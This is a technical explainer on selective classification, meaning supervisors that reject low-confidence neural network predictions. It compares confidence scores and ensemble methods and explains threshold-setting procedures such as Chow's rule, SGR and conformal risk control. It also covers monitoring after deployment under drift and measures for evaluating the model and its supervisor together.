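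A second family of scores compares a network's activations, the values it computes internally, with those it produced on the training data. Suppose a layer has just two activations, and training images of stop signs average (4, 1). The network labels two new images "stop". One produces (4, 2), at a distance of 1 from that average, and the other produces (7, 5), at a distance of 5. The supervisor would reject the more distant image first. Real layers have hundreds of activations or more, and some methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples instead of the average, or allow for how widely each class is spread.

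Both kinds of score mainly measure how unfamiliar an input is. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes distance scores as aimed more at unfamiliar inputs than at misclassification.

A supervisor can also get its confidence score from a second model. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) use one that places matching pictures and texts close together, and score a prediction by how close its text is to the picture. The model that made the prediction needs no retraining and can be a closed commercial product. The similarity score alone was fairly weak, so they averaged over similar examples from a reference collection and compared the predicted text with plausible alternatives.

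### Models trained to reject

An integrated rejector for three classes might have a fourth output for "reject" and return 0.40 for "stop", 0.20 for "yield", 0.05 for "speed limit" and 0.35 for "reject". The system rejects the prediction when the "reject" value is too high. Rabanser and Papernot name SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training as examples. These methods change either the network's structure or the penalty it minimises in training.

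| Approach | Extra training | Work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax, gap or entropy | None | One run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already has dropout | One run per sample |
| Deep ensemble | One full training per network | One run per network |
| Flipout network | A new network that is harder to train | One run per sample |
| Autoencoder | One additional network | One run of each network |
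| Distance to training activations | None, but someone must store the activations | One run and a search or comparison |
| Built-in reject option | The whole model, with the option included | About one run |

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) notes that an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction by the number of networks it contains. Running the networks in parallel saves time but takes more memory, which may rule it out on a small device.

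### Why only the order matters

Weiss and Tonella point out that variance and its square root, the standard deviation, are equally good scores because only the ranking affects a supervisor's decisions.

Rabanser and Papernot measure how much accuracy is lost when the confidence score ranks predictions poorly. They take the average chance of being right among the predictions a perfect ranking would accept, and subtract the average among those actually accepted. Suppose four predictions have a 95%, 90%, 60% and 50% chance of being right, and the supervisor can accept two. The best pair averages 92.5%. If the score puts the 60% prediction in second place, the accepted pair averages 77.5%, a loss of 15 percentage points.

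Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A score can be calibrated and useless for rejection, or badly calibrated and perfect for it. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibrated? | Use for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
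| Score 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | None |
| Score 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | No | Perfect, with a threshold of 0.985 |

Score 1 is right on average but gives every input the same value. Score 2 gives 98% confidence to predictions that are always wrong, yet a supervisor using it would reject every error and keep every correct prediction. The common complaint that softmax values are overconfident therefore doesn't show whether they are good for rejection.

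Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, divides the raw numbers by a constant before softmax. It is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of predictions by highest softmax value only when there are two classes, although *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* describes it as improving calibration without changing that ranking. With three or more classes and a constant of 0.5, for example, the highest value can rise from 0.60 to 0.70 for image A and from 0.55 to 0.75 for image B, which reverses their order.

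Rabanser and Papernot claim more cautiously that calibration methods of this type rarely change the ranking and so do little to improve rejection. They cite one study in which calibration could make rejection worse and another in which temperature scaling could help. Reversals like the one above may partly explain these effects. In their experiments, only calibration methods that used more of the network's internal features meaningfully improved the ranking.

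Sarkar and colleagues, citing Chow's 1970 work, note that the largest class probability is the optimal score if the model's probabilities are calibrated. For this to hold, the probability must be correct for each input, given all the information in that input. Passing the 80% test is not enough, because Score 1 passes it and is useless.

Calibration matters when someone acts on the confidence score itself. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. "No cancer" is probably the right prediction, but a doctor would want to know about the 30%. They therefore trained a supervisor to reject inputs whose confidence is unreliable, even if the prediction is likely to be right. Among accepted patients with a predicted risk of 70%, about 70% should go on to develop cancer. Their method reduced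 one measure of calibration error by 18 to 25% compared with standard confidence scores.

### Weiss and Tonella's comparison

Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 15 combinations of network and score. Three used an ordinary network with the highest softmax value, the gap or the entropy. The other 12 used dropout, an ensemble of 50 networks or a Flipout network, each with the four scores for repeated predictions.

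They tested these on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, European traffic signs, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet they used eight networks that others had trained, so they could test only the ordinary and dropout versions. Each dataset had a normal test set and one corrupted with changes such as noise or blur.

They set every threshold on normal validation data, separate from the test data, aiming for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They argue that nobody can set a threshold based on the errors it catches, because the errors available beforehand may not resemble those that occur in use.

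Every supervisor they tested gave a supervised accuracy at least as high as the model's accuracy alone, and usually much higher. These are some of the results on corrupted digits with the 10% target:

| | Accuracy without a supervisor | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, highest softmax | 76% | 96% | 49% |
| Dropout, mean softmax | 75% | 96% | 49% |
| Ensemble, mean softmax | 75% | 96% | 46% |
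| Ensemble, vote disagreement | 74% | 91% | 65% |
| Flipout, mean softmax | 71% | 93% | 51% |

Weiss and Tonella describe the improvement as a sixfold reduction in errors, from 24% of all predictions to 4% of accepted ones. Missed errors fell even further as a share of all images, to about 2%. But with one network and the highest softmax value, the supervisor also rejected about 38% of the correct answers, although the threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10%. The network classified 76% of all images correctly, but only about 47% of all images were both classified correctly and accepted.

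No confidence score was best in every case. Weiss and Tonella ranked the 15 combinations by S-score, which here gives supervised accuracy and acceptance rate equal weight, and averaged the ranks over thresholds and test sets. A lower rank is better.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, vote disagreement | 3.83 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 9.83 | 1.83 | 6.58 | 6.08 |
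| Dropout, mutual information | 5.00 | 6.83 | 6.50 | 6.11 |
| One network, highest softmax | 4.67 | 9.83 | 4.17 | 6.22 |
| One network, gap | 3.50 | 10.50 | 4.67 | 6.22 |
| Ensemble, mean softmax | 9.83 | 2.50 | 6.58 | 6.31 |
| One network, entropy | 5.67 | 9.67 | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| Flipout, range of four scores | 9.83–12.83 | 12.33–14.83 | 11.83–14.33 | 12.17–13.11 |

Vote disagreement in an ensemble has a clear lead, but part of that lead may come from a looser threshold. With 50 networks, the score can take only a limited number of values, so engineers can't always match a chosen false-alarm rate. On normal digits, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, vote disagreement accepted 95% of images, while the other ensemble scores accepted 88%. On corrupted digits, it accepted far more images than mean softmax, at a lower supervised accuracy, and this raised its S-score.

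Ensembles also benefited from more accurate predictions. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified 86% of images correctly without a supervisor, compared with 82% for a single network. That helps a system that can run an ensemble, but it isn't evidence that its confidence score ranks errors better.

Dropout did about as well overall as a single ordinary run, although it needs many runs per input. Its best confidence score had an average rank of 6.11, compared with 6.22 for the best single-run scores. On ImageNet, with only seven combinations available, the average ranks ranged only from 3.34 for dropout with mean softmax to 5.12 for dropout with mutual information.

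For most scores, about 20 samples gave nearly the same supervised accuracy as a much larger number. Vote disagreement was the exception because, with 20 votes, it can change only in steps of 5 percentage points. The dropout rate made little difference within reasonable limits, and rates of 20% to 30% generally worked well.

Flipout's poor results are partly due to how Weiss and Tonella built the networks. They replaced the layers of an existing design with Flipout layers and left the rest unchanged. On traffic signs, training sometimes failed completely, and they reported one successful run. They conclude that simply replacing layers this way is a bad idea and that Flipout networks might do better with careful tuning.

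Corruption also affected the four subjects very unevenly. It lowered a single network's accuracy from 97% to 76% on digits and from 74% to 50% on ImageNet, but barely changed it on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. The study's evidence about difficult conditions therefore comes mainly from two of its four subjects. Most of the networks were also small by current standards, and two of the designs came from programming tutorials, so the exact ranks may not carry over to newer models.

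### Later comparisons

Newer and larger studies mostly agree that the highest softmax value is hard to beat at catching errors. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues in which it remained the best score across many datasets and network designs. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that simple scores do well in large comparisons when the classifiers are well trained. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* draws a similar conclusion from earlier evaluations but also cites a benchmark on medical images under changed conditions in which no score was consistently best.

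Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct update in *probly*. They tested many methods on ImageNet with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They varied the share of rejected inputs, averaged the resulting accuracy and repeated the experiment three times. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in several different ways, so Hofman and colleagues suggest that the way an ensemble is built matters more than the way it represents uncertainty. Two "evidential" methods, which train one network to estimate how much evidence it has for each class, consistently did worse than the ordinary network.

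When the task was to detect images very unlike the training data, however, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network, while the evidential methods were again among the worst. A team that chose its confidence score using this test could adopt an ensemble that catches few additional errors on ordinary inputs.

The highest softmax value is therefore a sensible starting point for a classifier, and a score that needs more computation should replace it only if it performs better on labelled data from the intended use. Comparing scores from a single run of the model takes little extra work, because they can all be tested on the same predictions and labels. An ensemble is worth testing when the budget allows, particularly if its better predictions would be useful in their own right.

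### Combining checks and classifiers

A supervisor can use several scores or even several classifiers. Khokhar and colleagues describe nine designs, which they call fail-controlled classifiers:

- A self-checking classifier computes a trust score as part of its prediction.
- A watchdog timer rejects predictions that take an unusually short or long time.
- An input check looks for unfamiliar or damaged inputs.
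- An output check rejects predictions with low confidence.
- A safety wrapper monitors the input, the output and sometimes the classifier's internal values.
- Recovery blocks run classifiers one after another and use the first answer that passes its checks.
- Voting accepts an answer only if enough classifiers agree on it.
- Weighted voting gives some classifiers more influence than others.
- Stacking passes all the answers and trust scores to another classifier, which makes the final decision.

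They tested all but the first two. Three datasets were tables of measurements, and the task was to separate normal operation from attacks, software errors or faults on a metro train. The other three contained images of flowers, faces and food. Each test set included unfamiliar inputs, which made up 20% of the images and 8 to 20% of the tabular data. The output check rejected any prediction with a probability below 80%, and the safety wrapper combined it with an input check.

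These are results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The input check was a separate tree-based model.

| Dataset and errors without a supervisor | Supervisor | Missed errors, share of all inputs | Rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, 12.3% | Input check | 2.6% | 22.2% | 44% |
| | Output check | 12.3% | 0.1% | 30% |
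| | Both | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Metro train, 12.6% | Input check | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.6% |
| | Output check | 12.6% | 0.1% | 7% |
| | Both | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99% |
| Software errors, 6.2% | Input check | 1.8% | 6.6% | 66% |
| | Output check | 5.6% | 2.9% | 21% |
| | Both | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

The input check was nearly perfect on the metro data because the unfamiliar inputs were almost the same ones the forest got wrong. They made up 12% of the test set. The check rejected all of them, and the forest would have misclassified nearly everything the check rejected. On the network data, more than half of the rejected predictions were correct.

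The output check did badly mainly because of its fixed threshold. The forest rarely gave a probability below 80%, and a single decision tree always gave 100%, so the check had almost nothing to reject. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, the same threshold cut missed errors on the network data from 24.5% to 1.7% but rejected 62% of inputs. A fairer test would have set a separate threshold for each classifier.

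On images, the output check did much better. For DenseNet, an image-recognition network, averages over the three datasets were:

| | Right and accepted | Rejected | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 78.7% | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| Output check | 62.2% | 32.7% | 5.1% |

The input check's overall rejection rate of 3.2% doesn't fit another result in the same study, where the check rejected between 83% and 99% of unfamiliar images, depending on the dataset. If these images made up 20% of each test set, the overall rate should have been at least 16%. The 3.2% may come from a different test set, so it is weak evidence against input checks for images.

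Among the designs with several classifiers, voting missed the fewest errors on both tabular data and images, but it also accepted fewer correct answers than a single classifier. On tabular data, recovery blocks accepted about as many correct answers as the random forest alone and rejected many of its errors, though fewer than voting did. When Khokhar and colleagues ended the sequence with a decision tree that always answers, the system never rejected anything.

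These designs need more computation. Voting needs an answer from every classifier, although they can run in parallel. Recovery blocks need less computation on average if a fast classifier comes first and usually passes its checks, but in the worst case every classifier runs in turn. Voting also depends on the classifiers making different mistakes, because it can't catch an error they all share.

Stacking was the only design that increased the number of correct answers, and it did so only on the tabular data. Its final classifier learned that a rejection usually meant an abnormal input, so it could answer "abnormal" where the other designs would have rejected. It rejected none of the unfamiliar inputs in the metro data, yet its accuracy there was nearly perfect. This works less well with more than two classes, because a rejection gives little indication of which class is correct. On the images,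 stacking had lower accuracy than other designs and still missed many errors.

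## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

A threshold that works for one model can be useless for another, as happened with the fixed 80% cut-off that Khokhar and colleagues used. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold for each model. Each of the four common ways to do this controls one quantity and lets the others vary.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it controls | When it suits |
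|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The costs of an error and a rejection, and accurate probabilities | Average cost | The costs are known and the model is well calibrated |
| Fixed false-alarm rate | Normal validation data with labels | Share of right answers rejected | Nobody can predict what the errors will look like |
| Fixed acceptance rate | Recent inputs, without labels | Workload of the fallback | The fallback has limited capacity |
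| Target error rate | A labelled sample that resembles future inputs | Selective risk | Someone has to promise a limit on errors |

### Chow's rule

Suppose accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, rejecting an answer carries a penalty of *d*, and accepting a right answer carries no penalty. If the model's top answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for accepting it and *d* for rejecting it. Rejection has the lower average penalty when 1 − *p* > *d*, or *p* < 1 − *d*. Chow's rule picks the option with the lower average penalty for every input, so no other rule can have a lower average penalty overall.

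If the rejection cost *d* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so a system with a rejection cost of 0.5 or more should never reject. The cost can also vary between inputs, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), and the threshold then varies too.

The rule depends on the value of *p*, so a score that only ranks predictions well is not enough. Suppose *d* is 0.1 and an overconfident model gives 200 inputs a probability of 95% but is right on only 80% of them. The rule accepts all 200, and the 40 errors produce a loss of 40, whereas rejecting all 200 would have produced a loss of 20. An underconfident model might give 200 inputs a probability of 85% but be right on 98% of them. The rule rejects them all, for a loss of 20, although accepting them would have produced a loss of only 4.

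*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the true probability lies on. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Engineers can also ignore the theoretical threshold of 1 − *d*, try many thresholds on labelled data, and keep the one that minimizes the number of missed errors plus *d* times the number of rejections. This corrects for general overconfidence as long as the score ranks predictions reasonably well.

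The costs are often the harder part. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out that it is difficult to compare the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot with the cost of letting it make a mistake.

### A fixed false-alarm rate

Engineers can set the threshold by deciding what share of correct predictions they are willing to reject. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model gets 900 of 1,000 validation inputs right. They sort the confidence scores of those 900 predictions and put the threshold just above the 45th lowest. Because the sample is small, the false-alarm rate (the share of correct predictions rejected) on new inputs of the same kind could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 6.5%.

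Weiss and Tonella set their thresholds this way because nobody can sample future errors. In other detection tasks, people often choose the threshold with the best combined score for false alarms and missed errors. For a supervisor, that threshold would depend on whichever errors happened to be in the validation set.

However, a limit on false alarms does not control how many errors the supervisor misses. If the model's errors and right answers have similar scores, a supervisor that rejects 5% of the right answers will catch only about 5% of the errors.

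### A fixed acceptance rate

Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 scans a day and its doctors have time to read 200. The supervisor can then reject 10%. Engineers find the threshold by sorting the scores of recent scans and taking the value that cuts off the lowest tenth. They don't need labels, so this is the easiest of the four procedures to repeat.

If the hospital fixes the threshold, the number of rejected scans still varies by chance, typically between about 175 and 225 a day. Aiming to reject 9% of scans instead of 10% would keep the number at or below 200 on roughly 19 days out of 20. If results can wait until the evening, the hospital can instead rank the whole day's scans and send the 200 lowest-ranked to the doctors.

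*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model, which adds error costs to this approach. The model minimises a weighted cost of errors while keeping the share of rejections below a limit.

The error rate can change, however. On a day with 600 difficult scans, a supervisor that rejects exactly 200 has to accept at least 400 of the difficult ones. On an easy day, it sends the doctors 200 scans that the model probably read correctly.

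### A target error rate

If we choose the lowest threshold with at most 1% errors among the accepted validation inputs, the error rate on new inputs may be higher than 1%, because some thresholds do well on the validation set by luck and this method tends to pick one of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), accounts for this. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, a sample of *m* labelled inputs, a target error rate *r*\* and a small probability *δ* that the guarantee may fail.

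1. Sort the sample by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle. Count the *n* inputs it accepts and the *e* errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound *b* on the true error rate.
4. If *b* is below *r*\*, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat the last three steps, halving the search range each time. After *k* rounds, where *k* is log<sub>2</sub> *m* rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

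The bound is the value of *b* that solves

Σ<sub>*j*=0…*e*</sub> C(*n*, *j*) *b*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup> = *δ* ÷ *k*.

The left side is the probability of seeing *e* or fewer errors among *n* inputs if the true error rate is *b*. The algorithm divides *δ* by *k* because it tests *k* thresholds and each test could give a wrong result by chance. The last threshold it tries may narrowly miss the target, so engineers should check that the final *b* is below *r*\*.

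Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 93.5% of images correctly. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with *δ* = 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the supervisor accepted the predictions for 78.6% of the second set, and 0.92% of those were wrong.

The bounds they report seem too low, though. On the first set, the threshold accepted about 3,900 images with about 31 errors, for which the formula gives a bound of roughly 1.5%, not the published 0.99%. Their best-known result is an error rate of at most 2% on ImageNet with almost 60% of images accepted, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five. The formula gives a bound of about 2.3% for that result. A true 1% or 2% guarantee at this level of confidence would have required a stricter threshold.

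#### What the guarantee covers

The long-run error rate among accepted inputs is at most *b*, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the random choice of the labelled sample. This guarantee holds if labelled and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, and if engineers chose the model and the score without using the sample.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a model with a poor score has to accept fewer inputs to meet it. When Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted 60% of ImageNet photographs, 10% of the accepted predictions were wrong if they used the highest softmax value as the score, and more than 20% were wrong if they used a score based on dropout.

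The guarantee applies to the average error rate, so it doesn't protect any particular group of inputs. If 5% of accepted inputs come from a rare group with an error rate of 15%, and the rest have a rate of 0.25%, the overall rate is just under 1%. The guarantee also weakens if engineers try several scores or targets on the same sample and keep the best result, unless they divide *δ* by the number of attempts. Geifman and El-Yaniv left out this correction for the six or seven targets they tried on each dataset.

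#### An application to mass spectra

A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses. Software can identify a molecule by comparing its spectrum with a list of candidates, but it is often wrong. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) used SGR to decide which identifications to accept automatically. The rest remain tentative suggestions that an expert can check.

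Their ensemble of five networks ranked up to 256 candidates for each spectrum. It put the right molecule first for 13% of test spectra and in the top 20 for 48%. They set thresholds on half of the test spectra, with *δ* = 0.001, and checked them on the other half. When the right molecule only had to be in the top 20, the supervisor could accept up to 87% of spectra with a target error rate of 50%, a modest improvement on the 52% error rate without a supervisor. When the right molecule had to be first, the supervisor had to reject most spectra to meet its targets. The error rate on the second half was below the target in every case.

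Two features of the data limit how far this result applies to new samples. First, the test set contains 17,556 spectra of 2,998 molecules, or nearly six per molecule. The model probably tends to get spectra of the same molecule right or wrong together, so the test set provides less independent evidence than the same number of spectra from different molecules would. Second, the right molecule was always on the list of candidates. If a laboratory tests a compound that isn't on the list, any answer it gets will be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover such errors.

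#### Related guarantees

Conformal risk control, a newer method, instead guarantees that the expected loss on a new input is at most a chosen limit *α*. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the conditions for this guarantee. The loss must have a maximum value and move in only one direction as the threshold rises, and the data must be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the old and new inputs carries no information.

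If the loss is 1 for a missed error and 0 otherwise, engineers can lower the threshold as long as (missed errors + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is at most *α*, where *n* is now the size of the whole labelled sample. With 999 labelled inputs and a limit of 3%, they can allow up to 29 missed errors. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that this rule limits the average loss over all inputs, so it does not control selective risk. The paper proposes a single certificate for selective risk, acceptance rate and usefulness, because operators also need to know how often the system will answer.

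Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, provide separate methods for limiting total risk and risk per accepted case. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs and accepts 500. A 1% limit on total risk allows an average of 100 errors among the accepted predictions, so a fifth of them could be wrong. A 1% limit on risk per accepted case allows about five. Bai and Jin recommend limiting total risk when total harm must stay within a fixed amount, and limiting risk per accepted case when every accepted case should be low-risk.

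Their methods also work for errors of different sizes, such as the error in a predicted hospital stay. For each new input, they use the labelled data to calculate a number *E* so that *E* × *L*, where *L* is the unknown loss, averages at most 1. To limit total risk, the supervisor accepts an input only if *E* is at least 1/*α*. The loss on an accepted input is then at most *α* × *E* × *L*, which averages at most *α*.

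These conformal guarantees limit the average risk over many possible labelled samples, whereas SGR's guarantee holds with high probability for the particular sample used. If 1,000 teams each set a threshold with a conformal method and a 1% limit, their average risk would be at most 1%, but many teams could exceed that limit. If they used SGR with *δ* = 0.001, at most about one team should exceed its bound.

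*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines rejection with prediction sets, which list several possible answers. The method first selects which inputs to accept, then gives each one a prediction set with controlled risk. Rejected inputs go to the fallback without this guarantee.

### How many test inputs a claim needs

Suppose a supervisor accepts *n* independent test inputs and the model's predictions on them are all correct. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *b* for which (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *b* is about 3/*n*.

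| Claimed maximum error rate | Accepted test inputs needed, without an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

These numbers count only accepted inputs. At an acceptance rate of 85%, a team needs about 350 labelled inputs to get 300 accepted ones. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would then need about 470 accepted inputs to claim an error rate of at most 1%. Even a supervisor with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the team wants to claim, has a 78% chance of making at least one error on 300 accepted inputs and failing the smaller test.

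The inputs also have to be independent, and video frames are not. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but they might all show the same road in the same weather.

Safety-critical components have to meet much stricter limits. Aviation authorities generally want failures that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The strictest level of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of continuous operation. By the same arithmetic, showing that a device meets the IEC limit would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one device.

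Even an error rate of 0.01% is far from this, because a system that accepts ten predictions a second would let through about 3.6 errors an hour. For the whole system to be safe enough, almost all of these errors must be either harmless or caught by something else, such as a second sensor or a check across several frames. Testing the supervised model can provide one of the numbers in a safety argument, but it can't establish the failure rate of the whole system.

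### When inputs change after release

All four procedures use past data, and inputs can change after release. Weiss and Tonella's ImageNet results show what can happen to a fixed threshold. They set it for a false-alarm rate of 1% on normal photographs, using the highest softmax value, and then tested it on corrupted ones. These are averages over eight networks, and the last row follows from the two above it:

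| | Normal photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a supervisor | 74% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 79% |
| Supervised accuracy | 77% | 61% |
| Missed errors, share of all inputs | about 22% | about 31% |

The supervisor rejected more of the corrupted photographs, but not enough to offset the model's lower accuracy. An operator would have noticed the lower acceptance rate, but without labels nobody could have known that the accepted predictions had also become less accurate.

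Sometimes even the acceptance rate stays the same when the model starts making more errors. Suppose a country introduces a road sign that looks much like an old one but means something else. The model mistakes it for the old sign with high confidence, and the supervisor accepts the answer. If selective risk rises from 3.5% to 8% while the acceptance rate stays at 85%, missed errors in a system with 10,000 inputs a week rise from about 300 to 680 a week without any visible sign.

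Some methods allow for certain kinds of change. Bai and Jin extend theirs to covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. That would cover a hospital that starts to see older patients, but not a sign whose meaning changes. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) mentions adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting its prediction ranges as data drift so that they contain the true value as often as intended. This method can adjust only if someone finds out the true values soon enough.

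A new version of the model needs a new threshold as well, because retraining changes the scores.

### Checks during operation

The simplest check is to track the acceptance rate, which requires no labels. With 10,000 independent inputs a week and a normal rate of 85%, chance alone rarely moves it by more than 0.7 percentage points. Real inputs also vary with the season or the day of the week, so it is best to compare the rate with those from similar periods. An unexpected rise needs investigating too, since the model may have started giving high confidence scores to inputs it gets wrong.

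This check doesn't work if engineers keep resetting the threshold to maintain a fixed acceptance rate. In that case, they should monitor the threshold instead. If it has to fall from 0.80 to 0.65 to accept the same share of inputs, the model's confidence scores have dropped.

To find missed errors, people have to label a random sample of accepted outputs. The fallback often produces labels for rejected inputs, for example when a doctor reads a rejected scan. Those labels reveal false alarms, but every missed error is among the accepted outputs, which otherwise go unlabeled.

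Suppose a team labels 200 random accepted outputs each week and the normal selective risk is 3.5%, which is about seven errors. If the team investigates whenever it finds 13 or more, it will raise a false alarm about one week in 40. If the error rate doubles, it will have about a two-in-three chance of noticing in any given week. Lower error rates require larger samples, because at a rate of 0.1%, 200 outputs would usually contain no errors. A team with little time can label more of the outputs just above the threshold, where errors are more likely, and weight the results to correct for this. It still needs to label some outputs with very high confidence, since a new road sign that confuses the model would appear among them.

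Both checks should cover important groups separately. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) shows that someone can manipulate confidence scores to hide errors or to deny people a service while the model stays accurate. A lender, for instance, could make its model artificially unsure about certain applicants and reject their cases as uncertain. If the group is small, the overall acceptance rate might hardly change. Rabanser's defence includes calibration audits, which can detect artificially low confidence because the model is right more often than its scores indicate.

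### When a new threshold does not help

Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold always makes the accepted predictions more accurate if, and only if, the score has no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a range of scores in which predictions are more accurate, on average, than those with higher scores. Engineers usually assume that a higher threshold improves accuracy, but raising it past an inversion zone removes predictions that are more accurate, on average, than the remaining ones.

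The condition is easy to test on labelled data by dividing the predictions into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy. Doku did this for a model that assigned 10,000 hospital admissions to care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest of five bands to 94% in the highest. In an early analysis of advertising data, the same test showed that the confidence score was badly designed. Customers bought something in 9.3% of the low-confidence sessions but only 6.9% of the medium-confidence ones. Replacing the hand-made score with a trained one corrected the order.

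Doku argues that the source of the uncertainty determines whether rejection helps. Structural uncertainty comes from too little data, as with a new customer. Contextual uncertainty comes from circumstances that the model's data doesn't capture, such as a change in a customer's taste. Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings. The confidence score was based on the number of earlier ratings available to the model, on the assumption that more data meant a better prediction. One test used new users and another used ratings from a later period. The table gives the root-mean-square error in rating points, an average that gives large errors more weight.

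| Share rejected | New users, number of ratings | Later period, number of ratings | Later period, ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Rejecting more predictions reduced the errors for new users, but for later ratings, the accepted predictions had larger errors when a quarter were rejected than when none were. A user with hundreds of old ratings got a high confidence score, even though the user's tastes might have changed since. Disagreement among five models was a much better basis for rejection, although in one case rejecting more predictions slightly increased the errors.

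Doku then tried to fix the rating-count score by updating how the system translated it into decisions. The later ratings formed four blocks of 5,000, and the system used each block to recalibrate for the next. With 15% of predictions rejected, the average error was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without it. Almost all of this difference comes from the first block, where the two methods should have given the same result because there was no earlier block to learn from. Their results were nearly identical in the other three blocks, so recalibration made no real difference, although Doku concluded that it made things worse.

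A new threshold changes how many predictions the supervisor rejects, but not how its score ranks them. If drift has caused the score to rank correct predictions for rejection ahead of incorrect ones, engineers need a different score or a retrained model.

The evidence that rejection can do harm under drift is thin, as Doku acknowledges, because it comes mainly from this one set of film ratings. The increase in error was also small, at less than 1%, and a count of past ratings is a cruder score than most supervisors use. But the test for inversions is easy enough to repeat after release. A team that already labels accepted outputs can add the labels from the fallback, group the outputs by confidence and check whether the higher bands are still more accurate.

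## Measuring a supervised model at one threshold

Engineers have usually tested a model and its supervisor separately, measuring the model's accuracy and how well the supervisor detects errors. Weiss and Tonella argue that this doesn't show how well the two work together. When the supervisor rejects an input, the rest of the system never uses the model's prediction, so it doesn't matter whether that prediction was good. A test of the pair should therefore measure how good the accepted predictions are and how many of them there are.

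### What separate measures miss

In the running example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and its supervisor rejects 70 of the 100 wrong predictions and 80 of the right ones. Four common measures describe this supervisor as an error detector:

- Recall is the share of errors it rejects, here 70%.
- The false-alarm rate is 8.9%, as before.
- Precision is the share of its rejections that were errors, 70 out of 150 or 47%.
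- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.56. A harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of the two reciprocals, and it is low if either number is low.

Suppose a weaker model gets 600 inputs right, and its supervisor has the same recall and false-alarm rate as before. Or suppose engineers retrain the original model, and it now gets 50 more inputs right. The supervisor used to reject the model's wrong predictions on all 50 inputs, and it now accepts the correct ones.

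| | Running example | Weaker model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a supervisor | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| Recall of errors | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 67% | 90% |
| Supervised accuracy | 96.5% | 82.0% | 96.7% |

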